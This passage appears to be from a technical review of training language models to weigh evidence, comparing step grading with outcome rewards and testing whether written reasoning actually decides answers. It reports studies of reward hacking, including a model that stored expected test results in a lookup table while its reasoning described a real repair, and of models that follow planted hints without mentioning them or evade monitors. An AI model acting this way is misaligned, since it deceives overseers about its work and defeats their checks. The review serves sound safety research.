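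A program could grade the steps if the trainer had built the documents and knew how reliable each source was. But then the trainer would also know that the right probability is 36%, and could reward the model for stating a number close to it. Singh and colleagues did much the same when they scored football forecasts against past success rates. Step grading is more useful when nobody knows the right probability but people can still recognize a bad step, such as treating a rumor like an official record.

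### The first comparisons, in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. One imitated human-written solutions, a form of process supervision because it teaches the steps. Another trained on those of its own solutions that had the right final answer. The two models got similar shares of answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with right answers, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. In one, the second model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still calculated the right number of face masks.

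The researchers then trained reward models to pick the best of 96 solutions. With this selection, the outcome-trained model still had reasoning errors in 12.4% of its correct answers, compared with 3.8% for a model that used step labels for both training and selection. These rates are noisy because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

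The lowest rate was 3.4%, down from 14.0% for the best earlier model. It came from a model that first imitated human solutions and was then trained with a reward model that had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. This is probably because spotting a wrong step was easier for it than working out the answer.

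They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that training a model to predict whether solutions are correct makes it better at checking their steps. To explain this, the paper assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome. In the factory example, bad steps lead to the right verdict 36% of the time, so a grader trained on verdicts would get a much weaker signal about the steps.

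*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) moved to competition problems and used far more labels, about 800,000 for the steps of 75,000 solutions. Its reward model estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied them to score the whole solution. From many attempts at each problem, the model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

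The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions. This is strong evidence that training on step labels produces better graders, at least in mathematics. The study doesn't directly test whether it also produces better reasoners, because Lightman and colleagues never used the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions.

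### Questions without an answer key

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a broader case for process supervision in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, a 2022 essay for the research organization Ought. People often trust a result because they understand how someone reached it. Archaeologists, for example, trust the date of an ancient tool because they can reason about the layer of sediment it came from. Process supervision could therefore work where outcomes are known too late or never, as with the long-term consequences of a vaccine. It also gives the model no outcome measure to game.

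Their example of a good process is a review of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer checks whether each study addresses the question, has participants who resemble that person, is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer discards any study that fails one of these tests and summarizes the rest.

A grader could check each of these steps, but the procedure would teach a model to ignore weak evidence instead of giving it less weight. Suppose a claim starts at 50% probability and five independent sources, each right 60% of the time, support it. Its probability should rise to 88%, but a rule that excludes sources below 70% would leave it at 50%. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves call the procedure "far from a great process", but it shows that a checklist can look sensible and still easily reward a form of blanket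 distrust.

Ought concedes in its essay on process supervision that training a whole system on its results can almost always beat process supervision on any single metric. One commenter on the essay suggests that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent on specifying the outcome well.

### How much information an outcome contains

Step labels would be a waste of money if outcomes contained nearly the same information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this can be the case. Their learner sees complete attempts with only a total score for each. It looks for step rewards whose sums best match the totals, then trains on those estimates as if someone had labeled the steps. With high probability, its error in predicting how well a new policy (a way of choosing steps) will score is at most a constant times:

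H^1.5 × √(C × log(R ÷ δ) ÷ N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded attempts, R is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, and is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did. If the new policy checks a source's track record in 20% of attempts and the recorded attempts did so in 1%, C is at least 20. To keep the error constant, N must grow in proportion to C and to the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many attempts. This growth is steep, but slower than the exponential growth people had feared.

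The coverage condition is hard to meet, especially for language models. If no recorded attempt compares two sources, C is infinite for a policy that does, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If a language model's "situation" is all the text so far, covering the last step means covering the entire attempt, and exponential growth can return. The favorable bound therefore depends on treating many different texts as the same situation.

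Even perfect coverage wouldn't determine which reasoning the model learns, because the theorem assumes that the outcome score is the sum of the true step rewards. In the factory example, that sum would be 4 for the careful answer and 2 for the careless one, regardless of what had happened to the factory. A correctness reward instead depends on whether the verdict is right. A learner given such rewards can identify which steps lead to right verdicts, but those steps may include recall and shortcuts. The theorem by Wen and colleagues does address which reasoning becomes more common, but it assumes that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning.

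The paper's second result has the same limitation. It proves that a trainer can reward each step by its advantage, meaning how much the step improves the expected final reward. Trainers can estimate this without human labels by sampling several continuations from each step. But recalling a memorized answer greatly improves the chance of success, so a grader built this way would reward that recall.

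### DeepSeek's two approaches

DeepSeek avoided step graders when it trained R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, learned reward models, whether they graded steps or final answers, were prone to reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task well) in large-scale training, and retraining them took substantial resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that the team avoided step graders because it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

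Later in 2025, the company used a learned grader after all, to train a model to write proofs, which often have no final answer to check (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if they had fatal ones. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier grades the argument as a whole, so the researchers didn't have to define a step.

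The first version of the verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the faults it listed didn't exist. A model trained to spot false claims could likewise earn full reward for rejecting a false claim for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier had also supplied the reward.

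The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if the self-assessment rates it as such and identifies the real faults, and nothing if the self-assessment rates it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the model is rewarded for reporting faults but much more for fixing them. The trained model scored 118 out of 120 on a 2024 undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

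DeepSeek's early fears about graders therefore don't rule them out, but proofs suit this method unusually well. Confirming a reported fault in a proof is much easier than finding it, so in the last two rounds of training the researchers could replace human labels with repeated automatic checks. It is less clear that this would work for evidence, because two careful people can agree that a study's sponsor had a motive to exaggerate and still disagree about how far to discount the result.

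### Step grades and rankings in RLVR

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems with GRPO and varied the mix of rewards. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many. GPT-4o classified the errors, and the researchers measured the validity of the reasoning on 45 questions:

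| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

The step reward probably raised accuracy because it gives partial credit. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all five rollouts in a group will be wrong 77% of the time, and a correctness reward provides no signal. According to the paper's abstract, step-only training also produced more valid reasoning, but the table contradicts this. The model wrote long solutions that repeated and contradicted themselves. The reward may have encouraged this, since a solution with three right steps out of four scores 75%, and repeating two of the right ones could raise it to 83%. Giving the answer a small weight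 in the reward seems to have prevented this, although 45 questions are too few to be sure.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found a different way for right answers and good reasoning to come apart. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, and counted a right answer as reliable only if the written reasoning supported it. In one rollout, the reasoning arrived at −11, but the model gave 10 as its final answer, which was correct. A judge model checked for such mismatches on 2,500 test questions:

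| Training | Right answers | Reliable right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| RLVR | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| RLVR with a step grader | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| RLVR with a separate grade for each rollout's reasoning | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| RLVR with a ranking of right rollouts | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Nearly all of RLVR's gain came from answers that the model's own reasoning didn't support. Reliable accuracy reached about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps, then declined while ordinary accuracy kept rising. The step grader didn't help, perhaps because the model's reasoning drifted away from the kind the grader had learned to judge.

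In the most successful method, a judge compares all the right rollouts in a group and adjusts their rewards by up to 0.5 in either direction. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and the judge ranks one first, two in a tie and one last. Their rewards become 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the wrong rollouts still get 0. The advantages are then +1.79 for the best, +0.89 for each of the tied two, 0 for the right rollout ranked last and −0.89 for each wrong one. With a reward for correctness alone, the right rollout ranked last would have had an advantage of +1. Ranking was also more consistent than grading rollouts separately, with 38% lower variance in the rewards when the judging was repeated.

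Ranking has two weaknesses as a way to teach evidence weighing. The judge wasn't given the images, so it could assess whether the reasoning was coherent but not whether it described the picture correctly. And a rollout that weighs the evidence well but happens to reach the wrong answer still gets zero, as it would under a correctness reward.

### Checking sentences against documents

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies an entailment check like EvidenceRL's to every sentence of the reasoning and adds the result to a correctness reward. *GRACE* (2026) gives separate credit for quoting the right passage and for the answer, so someone has to mark that passage in advance.

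Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the entailment check to citations in the final answer. A correct statement earns 0.5, and its citation adds another 0.5 if the cited document supports the statement or cancels that 0.5 if it doesn't. A second stage of training adds unanswerable questions and a reward for declining them. On a score that averages correctness, citation quality and appropriate refusal, models that reason before answering gained 11.5 points and other models gained 7.0. On one dataset, though, a 4-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning fell from 62.5 to 51.3 on correctness.

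A model could game an entailment reward by paraphrasing the evidence, as it could with EvidenceRL, or by writing sentences too vague to be wrong. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) looked for both in a medical model and found little sign of either. The overlap between the model's sentences and the closest evidence was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for a version trained only on outcomes. Its sentences also mentioned slightly more specific medical terms. These checks suggest there was little crude copying, but they can't rule out recall.

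A more basic problem is that documents rarely entail judgments about their own reliability. A company's press release may entail that its drug works, but not that the company has a reason to exaggerate. An entailment reward therefore credits a model for repeating the claim but not for noting the company's motive.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Another option is to have the model imitate good weighing of evidence. Bayesian teaching uses supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to make a model copy the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' theorem. The model copies these guesses even when they are wrong, instead of copying the correct answers.

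In the factory example, the Bayesian program always guesses "false", but the correct answers vary. In a set of ten such claims, there is an 11% chance that most are true. In that case, a model trained to copy the correct answers might learn to side with the two blogs. Qiu, Sha and colleagues compared training on a Bayesian program's guesses with training on correct answers, and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026). *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their paper.

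The program's guesses should matter less when there are many examples, because lucky and unlucky guesses average out. Copying the program's probabilities would also be better for calibration, since a model that copies only its verdicts never learns that "false" has a 36% chance of being wrong. The method is limited to tasks where the trainer can specify how reliable each source is, because the program requires that information.

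### Gamed graders and missing expertise

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step grades can exploit systematic quirks in the grader. A model graded on the four steps in the factory example might learn to write a stock sentence about each source's reliability and then give the answer it would have given anyway. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned grader with checks a program can run. A program could confirm that the newspaper is among the documents and that the 36% follows from the stated reliabilities. But it couldn't check whether 80% was a fair rating for the newspaper unless someone had measured the paper's record.

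People may also disagree about how to weigh evidence well. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions to grade-school problems, and still had to discard about 20% of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with others or the problems were ambiguous. Annotators would surely disagree more about a contested medical study.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on supervising AI tests whether a judge rejects flawed solutions, not whether it finds the flaw. It provides solutions with expert-annotated errors in medicine, science and other fields for testing this. On some of the tasks, experts did better than the best models tested. The paper leaves open whether graders trained on mathematical steps will work in medicine or law. Other researchers are building graders for particular fields, such as the one for laboratory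 protocols in *BioPRM* (2026).

People who grade how a model weighs evidence should also see only the evidence that the model saw. Lightman and colleagues showed their labelers the correct final answers, which made sense in mathematics and sometimes helped the labelers clear up their own misunderstandings. But a grader who knows that the factory did close in March may mark down the careful answer for trusting the newspaper, and the grade would again depend partly on luck.

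## Checking whether the written reasoning decides the answer

A model can write a careful assessment of the evidence that has no effect on its answer. In the factory example, a model might settle on "false" as soon as it reads the claim, perhaps because most of the claims it saw in training were false. It could then write four sound steps about the blogs and the newspaper, and a step grader would give them full marks even though the model would have given the same answer without them.

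This is possible because a model can base its answer directly on the question and the documents, without using its written reasoning. Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. Faithful reasoning can still be poor. For example, if a model answers "true" because two blogs outnumber one newspaper, and writes that reason down, its reasoning is faithful.

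### Four tests

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides faithfulness into three requirements. Reasoning is sufficient if a reader could work out the answer from it alone, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. The four steps about the factory are sufficient because they lead clearly to "false", but they aren't necessary if the model had decided on its answer before writing them.

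Researchers mostly use four kinds of test, and each can mislead:

| Test | Sign of unfaithful reasoning | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and make the model answer | The answer stays the same | The first few steps may have properly settled the question |
| Swap in reasoning about something else | The answer stays the same | Ignoring irrelevant reasoning can be good judgment |
| Plant a hint that changes the answer | The reasoning doesn't mention the hint | A model can mention the hint and still ignore the rest of its reasoning |
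| Show a second model only the reasoning and ask for the answer | The second model can't tell | Clear reasoning may have had no influence |

### Hints that go unmentioned

In the hint test, a tester asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

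The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Training on outcomes raised these rates modestly before they leveled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

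Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models, with 498 questions. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. The share was 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion and 35.5% when it was an option presented as the model's own earlier answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final responses, so a user who reads only the response would usually not learn about the hint.

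The exact rates depend on how researchers classify responses. Young found that three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. If 20 answers switch to the hinted option and 5 of them would have switched anyway, even a perfectly faithful model would mention the hint in only 15 cases, or 75%.

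A model's mentions of hints can also give a one-sided view of which sources it trusts. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader would see how the model dealt with bad sources but almost never see it rely on a good one.

A hint may often affect the answer before the model writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the reasoning began predicted this as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning. This doesn't prove that the outcome was already fixed, since a probe could succeed by recognizing hard questions, on which a model may be more likely to use a hint.

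### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned two of the tests into scores that a trainer can track during RLVR. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning after each token and make the model answer at once. If the full reasoning has T tokens, let p(k) be the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens, and p(T) its probability after all of them. Then:

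causal importance = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) ÷ 2

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with probability p. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0% and the other 100%.

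Suppose we cut the factory reasoning only at the end of each of its four steps. One model gives "false" a probability of 50% after each of the first three steps and 95% after the last. The divergences are 0.205 three times and then 0, so its causal importance is 0.15. Another model gives "false" 90% after each of the first three steps and 95% after the last. Its causal importance is only 0.005, because the reasoning hardly changed the probability.

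To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. The score is 1 if its two answers match and 0 if they don't. This test is lenient, because the reasoning can leave out steps and still point to an answer. The original model's answer also isn't part of the comparison, so two identical mistakes by GPT-4o-mini score 1.

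Both scores need careful interpretation for true-or-false claims. A second model that only guesses "true" or "false" will agree with itself half the time. If a model's probability stays at 50% and then jumps straight to its final value, causal importance can't exceed 0.31, even if the reasoning alone decided the answer. Yu and colleagues favored tasks with more than two possible answers.

### What RLVR did on 40 tasks

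The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that had not been through RLVR, on 40 separate tasks, including geometry, logic puzzles and matrix manipulation. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer. The results show that RLVR is an unreliable way to produce faithful reasoning. They do not show that it generally destroys such reasoning, since neither score fell on a majority of tasks.

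Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. In geometry, the trained model worked out slopes and line equations that led to its answer. In matrix manipulation, its accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the actual operations.

This is probably because the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models did about 5 points better on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. Judging whether a claim is true could easily fall into the first group, since a model can always give a verdict without working anything out. A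 trainer could check by training a second model without reasoning and comparing the two models' accuracy.

### An early gain that fades

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports a more encouraging pattern in monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can tell what influenced the answer. In the paper's main test, another language model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether a planted hint affected the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. If it flags 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

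The researchers trained two small models with GRPO for 800 steps on different kinds of questions. The reward covered only accuracy and format. These are the average changes in monitorability:

| Training questions | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
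| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability usually rose quickly, then stalled or declined slightly. The early gains are somewhat exaggerated because they use the best result from several points in training, and random variation alone will make one of them look good. The gains also weren't universal, since training on science made one model's reasoning much less monitorable on coding questions and on a test for concealed abilities.

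The most helpful training questions were instructions with constraints that a program can check. Adding 600 steps of training on these after training on the other kinds raised one model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the other's from 0.42 to 0.57. Better performance on such instructions didn't predict better monitorability, so Xiong and colleagues credit the training itself, which may help because it requires strict attention to the prompt. Hard mathematics problems were the least helpful. A model trained on problems that it usually got wrong averaged 0.21, compared with 0.39 for one trained on easy problems.

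Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from stronger reliance on the reasoning. As monitorability rose, attention (a measure of which earlier text a model draws on) from the models' answers to the prompt increased, while attention to the reasoning generally decreased. This evidence is only suggestive, because attention is a poor guide to what causes an answer. They also tested reliance more directly by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed with it. For the larger model, the effect of this change on the answer mostly rose and fell with monitorability, which suggests that reliance may have increased after all.

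Monitorability can also fall as models become more capable. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in its model card for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says its concern comes mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

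### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measured different properties, monitorability and causal importance. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favors option B, and the model writes, "The professor suggests B, so I'll choose B." Monitorability is high because a monitor can see the hint's influence. But if the model would have chosen B without writing anything, the sentence has no causal importance. RLVR can therefore make reasoning more informative without making the answer depend on it.

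The starting models also differed. Xiong and colleagues used models that already wrote long reasoning, while Yu and colleagues used one that had never been trained to do so. Yu and colleagues' model tended to score higher after training on tasks where it had scored higher before, so a better starting point may explain some of the difference in results.

A result from Jia and colleagues shows the same split between mentioning a hint and relying on the reasoning. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Yet blocking access to the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answers less. The researchers treat this as a flaw in their measure of whether the reasoning is necessary. It may be, but a model that acknowledges hints more often could also depend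 less on its reasoning.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, observed both effects in the same models. They trained models to rate the quality of images, with a reward for agreeing with human ratings. Then they replaced each image's reasoning with reasoning that the same model had written about a different image. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that the model's scores put the images in exactly the same order as the human ratings:

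| Model | Own reasoning | Swapped reasoning, ratings of the image shown | Swapped reasoning, ratings of the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 7B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Trained to rank images, 7B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Trained to match scores, 7B | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Untrained, 32B | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Trained to match scores, 32B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The untrained models followed whatever reasoning they were given, even when it described the wrong image. The trained 7B models mostly ignored the swapped reasoning and scored the image they were shown. Their own reasoning had still become more useful. When the untrained 7B model used reasoning that the trained models had written about the same image, its correlation rose from 0.60 to at least 0.86.

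A model that ignores the swapped reasoning may be showing good judgment, because a good judge of images should disregard a description of the wrong one. Similarly, a fact-checker may be right to ignore false reasoning inserted by a tester. The tester should also insert sound reasoning about new evidence and see whether the answer changes. The untrained 7B model followed reasoning when it had some, but it did no worse when the researchers replaced its reasoning with meaningless filler, so it didn't need any.

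### Training the answer to depend on the reasoning

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One is to show the model a few worked examples before RLVR. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write reasoning for them as if teaching a student. The small model trained on the reasoning but not on the final answers, then went through RLVR as before. These are the approximate scores at the end:

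| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without worked examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. This suggests that the model had been taking shortcuts partly because it rarely produced useful reasoning for RLVR to reinforce.

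The other remedy adds causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Giving either score the same weight as correctness worked best. It made the reasoning more faithful at about the same accuracy, and rewarding one score generally improved the other. To save computation, the researchers estimated causal importance by cutting the reasoning only at every tenth of its length. They also worried that a model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when they removed such restatements.

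A model could also inflate its causal importance score by answering badly whenever its reasoning is cut short, much as a search agent could defeat the deletion test by giving up when its documents are removed. Comparing the model's accuracy after truncation with that of a model trained to answer immediately would help expose this.

A faithfulness reward also can't distinguish good reasoning from bad. In the factory example, the careful and careless answers would both earn full marks for sufficiency if each gave reasoning that clearly led to its verdict. Adding that mark to the correctness reward gives the careful answer an average of 1.64 and the careless one 1.36. The gap is the same 0.28 as with correctness alone, so the added reward makes the reasoning easier to inspect but does nothing more to discourage carelessness.

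Jia and colleagues changed the training update but kept the reward the same. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the tokens of the written reasoning contribute directly to the parameter updates. The model still sees the whole prompt, but training is less able to strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer.

They tested this on arithmetic problems with a guess from a "Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary RLVR, a 1-billion-parameter model increasingly followed the guess, even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned it. The problem is that the model usually left its source out of its reasoning. Following the guess may itself be sensible for a model that is bad at arithmetic. CoT Gradient made mentions much more common and improved accuracy when the guess was wrong. The researchers counted any reasoning that contained the guessed number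 as a mention, which is a lenient test, since the number could appear there as the model's own conclusion. But changing the guess in the reasoning affected the answer about as much as, or more than, changing it in the prompt, so the mentions seem to have influenced the answers.

In a second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and could earn the reward by storing the expected test results in a lookup table. Ordinary RLVR taught them to cheat this way while their reasoning described a genuine repair. Models trained with CoT Gradient still cheated, but their reasoning usually revealed it.

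The benefit also carried over to a kind of hint that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong ones. During ordinary RLVR, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. By the end of training with CoT Gradient, about 90% of the reasoning behind such answers at least implicitly reflected the hint, so a reader could see where the answer came from. The two methods produced about the same accuracy without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about equally often after either one, so CoT Gradient did not make it better at rejecting them.

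### When rewarding consistency backfires

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tried to teach a model both to resist misleading text and to write reasoning that matched its answer. VLMs are vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers defined faithfulness narrowly, checking only whether the conclusion in the reasoning matched the final answer, so a model that decides first and then writes a matching justification would pass.

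Even by this lenient standard, the reasoning became less faithful when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on questions about counting and spatial relations. The model's accuracy rose, but its answers increasingly contradicted its reasoning. Among existing models trained by reinforcement learning, those that best resisted misleading text also had the most contradictions. For example, when the researchers started a model's reasoning with a false statement, the model might continue to the wrong conclusion but still give the right answer.

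Next, they added a caption or the start of a line of reasoning to 40% of the training questions. Half the additions were correct and half were misleading, so the model couldn't do well by distrusting them all. This made the model much better at resisting misleading captions and somewhat better at resisting misleading reasoning, but the contradictions continued to increase.

The researchers then rewarded the model only when its answer was right and its reasoning agreed with that answer. This kept the reasoning and answers consistent, but when they combined this reward with the added captions and reasoning, the model learned a shortcut. It followed correct captions and correct beginnings, which easily earned full reward, without learning to tell them from misleading ones.

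The stricter reward may have removed a useful intermediate step. Under the earlier reward, a model could silently ignore a misleading beginning and still be rewarded for the right answer. Under the stricter one, it had to reject the beginning openly, which it may rarely have done. If only 5% of rollouts do so, 66% of groups of eight will contain none. No rollout in such a group earns the reward, so the group provides GRPO with no training signal for resisting misleading text.

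This failure probably isn't inevitable. Zhao and colleagues found that four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted the misleading text better than the open models and contradicted themselves less. They also warn that results varied widely between training runs, sometimes more than between sets of training questions. Worked examples helped in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so a trainer could try starting with examples that openly reject a misleading source and accept a sound one. This would give RLVR both kinds of reasoning to reinforce.

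## Testing whether good habits carry over to new tasks

People will use a trained model mostly on questions for which nobody has written a checker, such as whether a disputed study is sound. Training on checkable questions helps with these only if the habits it teaches carry over, and often they don't. For example, a model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03 on questions like those it trained on and 0.34 on SimpleQA.

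### A test plan

Suppose a trainer has taught a model to judge news claims using sources labeled with their measured accuracy. The model may have learned to look for reasons to doubt a source, or only to do arithmetic with the labels. To find out, the trainer can change the subject and the kind of unreliability separately:

| | Labeled accuracy | Unlabeled flaw |
|---|---|---|
| News (familiar subject) | A blog that is right 60% of the time | A photograph from an earlier event |
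| Medicine (new subject) | A health website that is right 60% of the time | A 12-patient trial paid for by the drug's maker |

The trainer should test the untrained model on the same questions to measure how much of the training gain remains in each cell. If the gain disappears wherever the flaw is unlabeled, the model learned to use labels. If it disappears for medicine, the habit is tied to news.

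Each question should also come in two matched versions, one where the documents agree and one where they conflict. A model that hedges equally on both isn't responding to the conflict.

Accuracy, confidence and use of evidence need separate scores, because a model with bad habits can do well on any one of them. It can get high accuracy through recall, avoid calibration error by always stating its average success rate, or respond to evidence by believing every document. The trainer can measure accuracy with the share of right answers, and confidence with the Brier score, ECE and AUROC. To test use of evidence, the trainer changes one fact about a source and measures how far the model's probability moves. With labeled sources, Bayes' theorem gives the correct distance. With unlabeled flaws, the trainer can at least check the direction and compare the movement with the effect of an irrelevant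 change. For example, a model should become less confident in a favorable drug trial when it learns that the drug's maker paid for the trial, but not when it learns which city hosted it.

Detecting a drop in accuracy on a new subject takes many questions. If a model gets 75% right on the familiar subject and 70% on the new one, the drop reaches two standard errors only with about 640 questions on each subject. Using matched versions of the same questions usually takes fewer, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

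### Making the comparison fair

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many reported gains from RLVR combine real improvement with the effects of unequal sampling budgets, a greater tendency to answer, and contaminated tests.

Sampling budgets matter because a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the trained model gets eight attempts and the untrained one gets one, even useless training will seem to work. Tu and colleagues retested seven published models with matched settings, averaging the results of 32 attempts per question. One model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from the reported 46.7% to 30.9%. But the published score was higher in only 8 of the 14 comparisons, and the average drop across all 14 was 2.2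 points. The comparisons show that scores depend heavily on the setup, but they include no untrained models, so they don't show that the training gains were illusory.

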